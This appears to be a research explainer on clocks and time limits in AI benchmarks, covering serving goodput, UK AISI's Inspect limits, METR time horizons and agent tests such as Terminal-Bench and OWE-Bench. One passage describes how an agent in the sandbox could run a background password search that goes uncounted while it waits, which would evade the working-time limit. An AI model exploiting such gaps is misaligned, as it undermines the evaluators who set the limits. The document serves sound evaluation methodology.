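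Two very different systems can get the same score if only their writing speed is measured. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that run language models on the AI chips in phones. Two of them, GENIE and llama.cpp, each wrote about 23 tokens a second once they had started, but GENIE read the prompt at 1,464 tokens a second and llama.cpp at 115. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, GENIE would take about 5 seconds in total and llama.cpp about 13. The paper reports the reading and writing rates separately, so readers can work out the total time for their own prompts.

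The Samsung phone in the heat test is a more extreme case. Its average of 10.8 tokens a second covers only the 60 seconds it spent writing each essay. It first spent 91 seconds processing the prompt, and over the full 151 seconds its rate was 4.3 tokens a second. The iPhone processed the prompt in half a second, so including that time hardly changes its rate. It was 2.4 times as fast as the Samsung when only writing is counted, and 5.9 times as fast over the whole wait. Tummalapalli and colleagues chose settings that kept the Samsung cool but slowed its prompt processing, so the 91 seconds don't show how fast the phone could process the prompt at its best, but they were part of the wait under the settings that produced the published speed.

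Testers who report the time to first token separately also have to state whether they measured it at the client or at the model server. Otherwise, the results cannot be compared, according to the IETF draft *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026).

### Window rules in current benchmarks

The best-known speed tests for AI hardware are the MLPerf Inference benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons. A 2024 version of their *Submission Guidelines* requires each scenario to run for at least ten minutes. AMD's published result log from the 2026 round still includes a check on minimum duration. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons (2026) added an interactive scenario with at least 4,388 requests, 99 percent of which must receive their first token within 1.5 seconds.

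| Benchmark or study | Warm-up | Window | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | | At least 10 minutes (2024 guidelines) | Must stay within a limit |
| Artificial Analysis | | | Included in output speed since November 2026 |
| Gaikwad | 100 requests or 10,000 tokens, whichever is greater | At least 60 seconds, preferably 300 | Reported separately, with an optional limit |
| Bhimani and colleagues | At least 120 seconds | 600 to 3,600 seconds | Reported separately, with a limit for goodput |
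| Wu and colleagues, text models | Usually one request | To a cutoff, or until the last request finishes | Included |

Blank cells mean the value is unknown, not zero. All three rules are unknown here for InferenceX, so it would help to find them before relying on any of its figures.

The IETF draft *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026) takes the 60-second minimum from a standard procedure for testing network equipment, where a single packet passes through in a fraction of a second. A language model can take longer than that whole window to generate one answer. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a throughput of 441,740 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 with 16,384 requests in progress, or about 27 tokens a second per request. The answers averaged well over 2,000 tokens, so a typical one took more than 74 seconds.

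The number of requests in a window matters as well as its duration. Gaikwad requires at least 1,000 requests for a 99th-percentile latency, which only 1 request in 100 exceeds. The windows that Bhimani and colleagues had to extend contained only 20 or 21 requests, and as few as three with the longest prompts. So few requests are probably enough to measure throughput or typical latency, but not the latency of the slowest 1 percent of requests.

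AMD's log labels its score "completed tokens per second", which suggests that it was calculated with the rule that gave 417 in the example above. The choice of rule makes little difference here because the answers averaged only 283 tokens. Even at 100 milliseconds per token, an average answer would take 28 seconds, so the error in a ten-minute run is at most 5 percent.

### Goodput under a delay limit

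Goodput counts only the requests that meet a delay requirement, and Bhimani and colleagues set two. Under both, the first token had to arrive within 3 seconds. The strict requirement allowed an average gap of at most 100 milliseconds between later tokens, and the loose one allowed 200.

Of the 47 combinations of model and hardware setup tested, 43 had their highest throughput with 64 requests in progress, the most tried. At that load, strict goodput was zero for all 47, meaning that no user got an answer at the required speed. A buyer who compared peak throughput would therefore mostly be comparing the machines at a load where every answer was too slow.

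Measuring goodput can also reverse the ranking of two setups. With two machines, an operator can run a separate copy of the model on each or split one copy across both. The results for the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Use of the two machines | Peak throughput | Best strict goodput |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on each | 262 tokens/s | 0.36 requests/s |
| One copy split across both | 218 tokens/s | 0.73 requests/s |

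Running a separate copy of the model on each of two machines produces 20 percent more text than splitting one copy across both, but splitting serves twice as many requests on time because both machines work on every token. Bhimani and colleagues calculated the figures for separate copies by doubling one machine's figures, which assumes the operator can divide the requests perfectly between the two.

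MLPerf instead fails the whole run if too many requests exceed the delay limit. A server that completes 10 requests a second with 98 percent on time has a goodput of 9.8, but it fails a rule that requires 99 percent, and the tester has to lower the load and try again. Such limits can greatly reduce throughput. StorageReview reports that a system of 288 NVIDIA chips produced 2.49 million tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf's offline scenario, which has no delay limit, and 1.56 million in the server scenario, which does. Some of that drop may come from the random arrival of requests in the server scenario rather than from the limit.

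The weakness of goodput is that someone has to choose the limit. MLPerf's limit on the first token is 1.5 seconds in the interactive DeepSeek-R1 scenario, but 3 seconds in the server scenario for another reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, according to Red Hat. The right value depends on the user. Gaikwad converts one token every 200 milliseconds to about 225 words a minute, which is roughly how fast many people read, so the loose requirement may be enough for someone reading along. A limit on the total time would be better for a program that needs the complete answer before it can continue, because a smooth stream doesn't help it.

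Near the limit, a tiny change in speed can determine whether all requests count or none do. Bhimani and colleagues launched each setup three times and measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For throughput, this never exceeded 10.2 percent. For goodput, it was typically 0.5 percent, but it reached 86.6 percent under the strict requirement and 173.2 percent under the loose one. Three launches give 86.6 percent when two agree and the third scores zero, and 173.2 percent when two score zero. A single launch of such a service could therefore have shown either a respectable goodput or zero.

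A limit on the average gap between tokens can also pass an answer that has a long pause. If a 256-token answer arrives with gaps of 50 milliseconds but freezes once for 10 seconds, its average gap is 89 milliseconds, so it passes the strict requirement. Goodput also treats a request that misses the limit by a tenth of a second the same as one that misses it by a minute.

Testers can avoid depending on a single limit by publishing throughput and latency at several loads, as in MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark that MLCommons (2026) introduced in March. Its charts connect the measured points with steps because a smooth line can suggest performance that no one has achieved. CoreWeave's result comes from this benchmark. The company headlined its throughput at the highest load and reported in a footnote that 5 percent of requests waited more than 5.77 seconds for the first token. At that load,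 the service would have failed the 1.5-second limit in MLPerf's interactive scenario. CoreWeave described the figure as "sustained performance, not a burst number", but its announcement doesn't give the length of the run.

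## Deciding whether waiting counts

An agent waits for the first token of an answer, and may also wait for a busy provider to accept its request, for a free machine to run its commands, or for a person to approve an action. An evaluator has to decide which of these waits to include, and can choose among several ways of measuring time.

| Clock | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
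| Wall-clock time | All the time from start to finish | Nothing |
| Working time | Model calls, commands and other tool calls | Recognised waits, such as waiting for a rate limit to lift |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads or writes | The speed of the hardware and the time that tools take |
| Turns, or steps | Calls to the model | The length of each call |
| Simulated time | The time the evaluator assigns to each action | Any real time that passes while the simulation is paused |
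| Human time | The time a skilled person needs for the same task | The agent's own running time |

A rate limit is a provider's cap on how much a customer may send in a given period.

Token and turn counts are the easiest to reproduce because they don't depend on the server, but they can miss a lot of time. A command that runs for an hour may use almost no tokens, and a one-line reply counts as one turn, the same as a long chain of reasoning. A token count that includes what the model reads also grows quickly over a long run. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation and the model rereads all of it each time, it has read a total of 55,000 tokens by the end of the tenth turn.

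### One run under Inspect's two limits

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a time limit, which counts all elapsed time, and a working limit, which subtracts waiting. This waiting includes queuing for a model connection or a shared machine, failed requests and the pauses before retries, and the time a person takes to approve an action. When a run reaches either limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect.

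According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the pause before a retry starts at 3 seconds and grows exponentially to 25 minutes by the tenth request, which is consistent with doubling each time. If so, eight failures in a row would add 3 + 6 + 12 + … + 384 = 765 seconds of waiting, or 12 minutes 45 seconds.

Suppose an agent fixes nine faults in a program, and the provider rejects one of its requests eight times before accepting it. The two clocks would record the run as follows, ignoring the few seconds the failed requests themselves take.

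| | Wall-clock time | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 6 min | 6 min |
| Commands | 3 min | 3 min |
| Pauses before retries | 12 min 45 s | 0 |
| Total | 21 min 45 s | 9 min |
| Throughput | 24.8 faults an hour | 60 faults an hour |

The agent finishes with a minute to spare under a 10-minute working limit, but under a 15-minute time limit, Inspect stops it during the pauses and probably scores it as a failure.

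Subtracting waits is harder when an agent does several things at once. UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.util* describes a flaw in Inspect's working clock, which doesn't count the work that a parallel tool call or a second agent does while another part of the run is waiting. If a second agent had worked during all the pauses in the example, Inspect would have recorded 9 minutes for a run that contained 21 minutes 45 seconds of work.

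UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in Inspect version 0.3.283, released on 21 October 2026. Inspect now counts model calls, commands and tool calls as working time even while another part of the run is waiting. The run with two agents would therefore use 21 minutes 45 seconds of working time and exceed its 10-minute limit. A fix released six days earlier made Inspect count overlapping waits only once. Working times for agents that work in parallel are not comparable before and after these changes, so a tester should state which version of Inspect they used.

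The fix is only partial, because Inspect still doesn't count background processes during a wait, or commands that an agent running inside the sandbox (the isolated computer used for the test) issues on its own. An agent could start a long password search in the background that would run uncounted while the model waited for a retry. UK AISI therefore advises testers to always set a wall-clock limit as well, such as 30 minutes alongside a working-time limit of 10 minutes.

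Working time can also be too long. For a few providers, Inspect can't separate a successful request from retries inside the provider's own software, so it counts some waiting as work. Two equally fast models could then get different working times because they came from different providers.

### The case for leaving waiting out

A delay on a busy server is weak evidence of what a model can do. Under a wall-clock limit, an agent can fail a task that it would have passed when the server was less busy. Suppose an agent would solve 60 of 100 tasks without delays, but queues push 30 percent of its runs past the limit, regardless of the task. Its score would fall to 42. An evaluator who repeated the test at night might get 60 and wrongly conclude that the model had improved. Evaluators can also cause the delay themselves by running many tests at once on the same account.

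*ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's platform for testing agents, reports that commercial models scored lower in live runs, largely because of frequent rate limits. The researchers left these results out because they couldn't reproduce them. This is some evidence that counting waiting time makes results harder to repeat, but they don't give the size of the drop, so it doesn't show how much waiting usually affects scores.

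However, agents partly cause some waits. An agent that sends five times as many requests will reach a rate limit sooner, and a customer with the same account would have to wait too. Working time, which excludes these waits, is a reasonable measure of whether the agent can do the task, but it will overstate how many tasks the customer can complete in a day.

### When a late answer is wrong

Computer vision researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed. An object detector is a program that finds things such as cars and pedestrians in an image. Testers usually gave it one image at a time and scored its answer against that image, however long the answer took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, instead tested detectors on street videos with 30 images a second. At each new image, they compared the detector's latest finished answer with the true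 positions of the objects at that moment.

Their most accurate detector took 700 milliseconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to move almost 10 metres. The scores below are average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector finds and locates objects.

| Detector and test | Time per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and accurate, delay ignored | 700 ms | 38.0 |
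| Slow and accurate, delay counted | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast and less accurate, delay counted | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium speed, delay counted | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium speed, with better scheduling and forecasting, delay counted | 93 ms | 17.8 |

Counting the delay removed more than four-fifths of the best detector's score and put a faster detector ahead of it. The fastest detector also did badly because its answers were poor, even though they were on time. Li and colleagues recovered part of the loss by predicting where each object would be when the answer was due. Making the detector wait for a new image also helped a little, because it stopped processing images that were about to go out of date.

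They then simulated a computer with unlimited graphics processors, which raised the best score only to 20.3. Extra processors let the system analyse more images at once, but each answer still takes time. Most of the gap therefore came from that delay rather than from images queuing for a processor, so a laboratory with more processors could not have removed it.

Faster detectors have since narrowed the gap. *StreamYOLO* (2022) notes that once a detector finishes before the next image arrives, more speed doesn't improve its score, because the test always compares its answer with the next image. The remaining task is to predict that image. So the choice of clock matters much less when the world changes little during the delay.

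### Gaia2 with and without thinking time

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language-model agents. Its tasks take place on a simulated smartphone, where messages arrive and appointments come due while the agent is working. In one time-sensitive task, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

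The time-sensitive tasks can run in two modes. In the default mode, the simulation pauses while the model produces its response, then moves its clock forward by the time the response took, excluding time lost to repeated server errors. In "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model took to respond.

| Model | Thinking time counted | One second per action |
|---|---|---|
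| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 0.0% | 34.4% |

The choice of mode reverses the ranking. GPT-5 solved 34.4 percent of the tasks when its thinking took almost no simulated time, and none when its thinking took as much simulated time as real time. An evaluator who saw only the second result could wrongly conclude that GPT-5 didn't understand schedules and deadlines, and one who saw only the first might give it a job in which it would always be late.

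GPT-5's other settings show the same trade-off. With thinking time counted, it scored 5.2 percent on the time-sensitive tasks at its minimal reasoning setting, 2.3 percent at low and zero at high. On tasks that require a long series of correct actions, its score rose across the same three settings, from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 percent. More reasoning doesn't always lower the time-sensitive score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5 percent on those tasks with extended thinking and 8.1 percent without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

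Slow thinking explains only part of these low scores. Even in instant mode, GPT-5 failed almost two-thirds of the tasks. Some tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, and the harness could perform only one at a time. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between the modes is still useful because only the clock changed.

One compromise, used in the default mode, is to count the model's thinking time but not server faults. *ARE* defends this on the grounds that inference speed is a property of the model and server failures aren't. But inference speed also depends on the service. A provider can serve the same model on faster chips, or with fewer customers per machine, and the agent will then meet more deadlines. The result therefore applies to a model on a particular service.

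### Agents in games that don't wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) avoided this dependence on the provider by measuring time in tokens. Its three games, including a version of Snake, moved forward after the model had written a set number of tokens. If the agent hadn't chosen an action by then, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

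An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per move, but 0.05 with 4,000. A test that waited for every move would have hidden this weakness. An agent that always answered quickly was unaffected by the smaller token budget, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues did better by running two models together, one planning and the other acting on the unfinished plan. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the token budget shrank.

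To check the token clock against real time, they fitted a line to the running times of their experiments on DeepSeek's public service. Each token took about 0.047 seconds, and the number of tokens explained 99.9 percent of the variation in total time. This supports using tokens as a clock for one model on one service, but it doesn't show that each answer arrived when predicted, because delays can average out over a whole run. They also repeated the three games in real time, with a move every six minutes, and the pair again did best in all of them.

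At 0.047 seconds per token, the "fast" games allowed about three minutes per move. A service ten times as fast would let the model write 40,000 tokens in those three minutes, more than it was allowed in the slowest games. Readers therefore need to know the service's speed to predict from a token-clock score how the model would perform under a real deadline.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, provide evidence that missing a deadline is partly a matter of skill, so faster chips alone may not solve the problem. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake. Some copies learned in games that waited for each move, and others in games that kept going. In the test, the game advanced after every 50 to 400 tokens, so hardware speed made no difference.

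The copies trained in games that waited for the agent lost at least 97 percent of their reward under high time pressure. In Snake, with 50 tokens between updates, such a copy earned a reward of 0.02. Training in games that didn't wait raised this to 0.55. The reward reached 0.85 when the agent also saw each change in the game while still thinking and the time pressure rose gradually during training. On a version of Snake the agent hadn't practised, the same changes raised the reward from 0.01 to 0.60.

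Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger agents. But all the copies started from the same model and had the same number of tokens, so the difference came from what they had learned about when to think and when to act, which a clock that stops during thinking cannot measure.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known time figure in AI evaluation, the 50 percent time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software. It measures each task's length by the people's times, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

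A model with a time horizon of four hours can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours are the person's working time, not the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't report exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the agent's setup.

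A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, but the term is easily misread as the agent's running time. METR (2026) lists this first among common misinterpretations. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. If the agent worked four times as fast as a person, it would finish a task of that length in about 72 minutes. It is also a mistake to treat a long run as evidence of a long time horizon. An agent that needs 30 hours for a task that takes a person two hours has shown that it can do a two-hour task.

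Suppose two agents each complete half of all four-hour tasks, but one takes 20 minutes per attempt and the other takes eight hours. Both have a time horizon of four hours, but their throughput differs by a factor of 24. In a day, a single copy of the first can make 72 attempts and complete about 36 tasks, while a single copy of the second can make three attempts and complete one or two.

Real agents differ in this way too. *your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its own company's harness. Claude passed more of the tests on average (65.1 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for GPT-5.5), but its runs averaged 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5.

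The time horizon also doesn't measure the volume of work. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that did this would have replaced 1,000 hours of human work without showing that it could handle a task longer than an hour.

Measuring human time also involves choices. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would lengthen its human times by about 25 percent. It also leaves out failed attempts. Treating a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes longer than three hours would lengthen the times further.

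In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks were barely harder for AI as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but clearly harder beyond that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). That article also cites MIT Technology Review's judgement that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complex.

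### Choosing the clock from the claim

An evaluator can decide whether to count a wait by imagining that it had been ten times as long. They should count the wait if the extra time could make the claim false, and leave it out if the claim would still be true.

| Claim | Suitable clock |
|---|---|
| The model can solve this kind of problem | Tokens or working time, with a generous wall-clock limit as a backstop |
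| The model decides quickly enough when the service is working normally | Simulated time that includes thinking but not server faults |
| This service will meet its users' deadlines | Wall-clock time, including server faults |
| One account can complete this many tasks a day | Wall-clock time, including rate limits |
| The model can do tasks that take a person four hours | Human time |

An evaluator may need to report two times for a single run if it supports two claims. Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes of working time to carry out a simulated cyberattack, and a person has to approve 20 of its actions, at five minutes each. Inspect would record 30 minutes of working time and 130 minutes of wall-clock time. The working time helps show whether the agent can carry out the attack within a given amount of work. The wall-clock time shows how much time defenders would have to notice the attack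 with the approvals in place. Reporting only the working time would leave out the 100 minutes that this safeguard added.

If an agent waits for only 2 minutes of a 60-minute run, the rates with and without waiting time differ by about 3 percent, and either is good enough unless the agent is close to a deadline.

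## Setting the time limit in a capability test

After choosing a clock, the evaluator has to set the time limit. The limit makes the score partly a measure of throughput, because only work the agent finishes before the cut-off counts. An agent may therefore fail a task that it could have finished with another ten minutes.

Suppose evaluators give three agents the same 100 tasks. Agent A can solve 80 of them, with solution times spread evenly from 0 to 60 minutes. Agent B can solve the same 80 but takes twice as long on each. Agent C can solve only 50, all within 20 minutes.

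| Time limit | Solved by A | Solved by B | Solved by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| 120 minutes | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Under the 30-minute limit, C comes first and B last, although B can solve 30 more tasks than C. Under the 60-minute limit, A looks twice as capable as B, and under the 120-minute limit they tie. In general,

score at limit T = p × F(T)

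where p is the share of tasks that the agent can solve with unlimited time, and F(T) is the share of those that it solves within T. For B at 60 minutes, this is 80 percent × 50 percent = 40 percent. A fast agent that could never solve more than 40 percent of the tasks would get the same score. With several limits, the evaluator can see whether the score has levelled off, and the level it reaches is an estimate of p.

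To set the limit, an evaluator

1. checks that a known correct solution runs within the limit, with time to spare;
2. runs the agents under several limits, each about twice the last;
3. plots the score against the limit and records how many runs hit it;
4. chooses the limit that matches the claim.

### Checking that a correct solution fits

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents do through a command line, such as compiling a program. Each task has a known correct solution and limits on time, memory and processors. In version 2.0, the task writers based these limits on their own use, and some were too tight. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the tasks and repaired 28 of them to make version 2.1. They raised the tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the known solution needs. The repairs changed the time limit of four tasks, the memory limit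 of seven and the processor limit of two.

Under this rule, a task whose known solution takes 12 minutes must have a limit of at least 18 minutes. Even that may be too short for a capable agent, because the known solution is a finished script and the agent has to work out what to do. If the script spends its 12 minutes on one long build, an agent that thinks for 5 minutes, gets the first build wrong and builds again needs 29 minutes. Buchanan and colleagues considered tuning the limit for each task, but this would have taken many more runs and added another subjective choice.

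The test machine matters too, since the same build takes longer on fewer processors. In 2026, Anthropic found that changing only the test machines' configuration could shift agents' coding scores, as Buchanan and colleagues note.

### Extending the limits on Terminal-Bench

Under the standard time limits of Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of failed runs timed out. The share ranged from 18 percent with Google's harness, Gemini CLI, to 68 percent with Anthropic's, Claude Code. Each harness ran a different set of models, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison of the harnesses. They exclude runs that broke down for outside reasons, such as a crashed machine.

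A timeout doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded with more time. To test this, Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original, which turns a 15-minute limit into eight hours. They did this for only some of the agents because of the cost.

Longer time limits removed most of the score difference between two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's basic harness, Terminus-2. Under the standard limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex. With limits 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Each comparison used the same model in both harnesses, so most of Codex's lead came from speed. The speed is useful to a customer who is waiting for the result, but the lead is poor evidence that Codex lets the model solve harder problems.

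Some tasks remained unsolved even with the longest time limits, although few runs hit those limits, apart from those of the small Qwen 3.5 models. The standard limit had hidden some of the smaller open models' ability, but with more time their scores still levelled off below those of the stronger models.

### Rankings from a few minutes to a full day's work

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) compared six models at eight time limits on 26 engineering tasks, which range from speeding up a database to designing an aircraft. Each task has a full limit of between 4 and 18 hours, with a median of 8, and seven shorter limits made by repeatedly halving it, down to 1/128. An agent scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the starting solution and 100 if it reaches an estimate of the best attainable result, with no pass mark.

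| Share of full limit | Limit on an 8-hour task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 3.75 min | 8.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1/64 | 7.5 min | 11.1 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1/32 | 15 min | 14.7 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1/16 | 30 min | 21.1 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
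| 1/8 | 1 h | 27.6 | 26.6 | 22.1 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 1/4 | 2 h | 32.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 1/2 | 4 h | 38.6 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 31.6 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Full | 8 h | 44.2 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 41.6 | 12.4 | 11.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 5 to 7 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at time limits up to an eighth of the full limit. The two were about level at a quarter, and Astra was 10 points behind at the full limit. The 95 percent interval for that last gap is 3.7 to 17.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An evaluator using a one-hour limit would therefore recommend a different model from one using an eight-hour limit, and each recommendation would be correct for the limit used.

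However, only three of the 15 pairs among the six models ever swap places as the time limit changes. One of those, Opus 5.5 and Sol, swaps only at the full limit, where 0.4 points separate them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 come fifth and sixth at every limit. Even the shortest limit is enough to tell whether Astra is better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

Scores were still rising at the full time limit. The last doubling added 11.1 points for Fable and 5.6 for Astra, so Fable's score of 54.6 is probably not the most it could achieve with more time. But each extra hour adds less than the one before. At the average gains, Fable would add 12 points in the second hour of a task with an 8-hour limit, but only 2.8 points an hour over the last four. This can be hard to see on a plot that doubles the time at each step, because the line may look straight while the gain per hour falls.

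The seven shorter time limits add up to 127/128 of the full limit, so running an agent once at each of them takes no more time than one extra full-length run. A single run at a limit longer than the original can take more time than all seven shorter runs combined.

The two companies' models also spend their time differently. Astra and Sol work until the limit and often leave commands running in the background. Fable and Opus usually stop early, and when the limit is long, they spend roughly half of their running time waiting for commands to finish. At the shorter limits, model calls took up 93 to 99 percent of the time in the median GPT run, compared with 32 to 73 percent in the median Claude run.

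A faster model service would therefore help the GPT models more. Doubling the speed of model calls cuts a run to 52.5 percent of its original length if the run spends 95 percent of its time on those calls, but only to 75 percent if it spends 50 percent. A change in serving speed alone could alter the ranking.

The result would also have been different with a limit on tokens or money. Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached, and Fable overtook it only by using more tokens than Astra ever did. At the full limit, Fable used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt at a cost of $105, while Astra used 89 million at a cost of $235.

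### Agents that plan around the stated limit

On Terminal-Bench, the time limit lowered scores mainly by cutting runs off. On OWE-Bench, it also affected agents that never reached it. Opus 5.5 hit the limit in 1 percent of its runs at 1/128 and in none at the other shortened limits, but its score kept rising as the limits grew. It used 60 to 75 percent of the time allowed at each limit.

Cole and colleagues ran Opus 48 times on the aircraft task with an eight-hour limit and compared the results with runs under a four-hour limit, changing nothing else. The instructions stated the limit in both cases. Opus scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours (95 percent interval 8.2 to 20.7), although no run reached its limit. On a storm surge forecasting task, the gain was 7.1 points.

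Opus's gain on the aircraft task under the eight-hour limit is more likely due to slower pacing than to work done after the first four hours. The task allows twelve test flights, and Opus stopped soon after the last one. It typically made that flight 79 minutes into an eight-hour run but 51 minutes into a four-hour run, so it had less time in the four-hour runs to improve the design between flights. The extra hours can't easily explain the gain, because only ten of the 48 eight-hour runs lasted more than four hours. If the other 38 had done no better than the four-hour runs, those ten would have had to score about 69 points higher on average to produce the whole difference.

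Raising the limit to 16 hours added another 10.8 points to Opus's score and increased its average working time from 2.5 to 8.9 hours. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether the limit was 8 or 16 hours. A change in the stated limit can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two models even if neither runs out of time.

A common shortcut is to run an agent once under a long limit and read off what it had achieved at each earlier time. On the aircraft task, however, Opus spent its test flights faster when it had less time, so the evaluator should run the shorter limits separately. Cole and colleagues tried a version of the shortcut on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging the functions in a program. The state of a full-length run at half time scored about the same as the result of a half-length run, so the shortcut may work for tasks like these.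 In either case, the evaluator should report both the limit stated in the instructions and the limit the software enforced.

### What to score at the cut-off

Terminal-Bench 2.1, like Inspect, grades whatever the agent has produced when a run hits the time limit. Of the timed-out runs it grades, 11.8 percent pass. A timed-out run may pass because, for example, the agent had finished the work and was still checking it.

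In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Each task required the agent to find and operate a specialist AI model, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. The researchers limited time rather than tokens because most of the time in a typical run went to executing code. About 19 percent of runs ran out of time, and a run that hadn't submitted an answer by then got no score.

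Leaving unfinished runs out of the average can make extra time look harmful. Suppose six of ten runs finish within 5 minutes, with an average score of 0.9. With 20 minutes, the other four finish too, with an average of 0.5. The average of the finished runs falls from 0.9 to 0.74, even though no run got worse. If unfinished runs count as zero, the average rises from 0.54 to 0.74.

This may have happened with the smallest of the three Qwen3.5 models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested. Extending the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes raised the share of runs that finished but lowered their average score by 0.067, on a scale where 0 is what the language model achieves alone and 1 matches the specialist model. The drop disappeared when they compared only configurations with at least three finished runs under every limit. For the largest model, extra time raised the share of finished runs and increased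 their average score by 0.025.

Extra time sometimes seems to make results worse. The galaxy task is scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Agents that received no extra information scored −0.43 with 5 minutes and −0.71 with 20. The decline remained when Wiedmann and colleagues compared only configurations that had finished runs under every limit. They suggest that these agents used the extra time to continue with a wrong approach. Agents that knew how to load and run the specialist model improved from −0.61 to −0.38, and agents with a full recipe for the task scored 0.75 under all three limits.

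A time limit that hardly affects one model may affect another much more. Wiedmann and colleagues varied four settings, and the time limit had the largest effect of the four on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For the Qwen models, the amount of information mattered far more than the time limit.

Chance also affects the results, because small delays can determine whether a run finishes in time. In 42 percent of configurations, some of the five repeated runs finished and others didn't. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that it takes about five runs to compare configurations reliably, so a curve based on a single run at each limit could be very misleading.

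Another option is to count the best result the agent achieved at any point. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did this for five games with a 12-hour limit. They compared agents that could only improve their solution with agents that could also rewrite parts of their own harness. Rewriting the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The averages cover only two runs per game, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with harness rewriting on two of the five games.

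A short test would have given that method little time to work. The agent could revise its harness after three submissions or 120 minutes, whichever came first. If it made fewer than three submissions, a two-hour test would end just as the agent could make its first revision.

A longer time limit can lower the score of an agent's last submission, but not the agent's best score. On the OWE-Bench aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. The loss was usually small. In the cases that Cole and colleagues checked, the last submission scored on average less than 2 points below the agent's best.

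### Time elapsed and time worked

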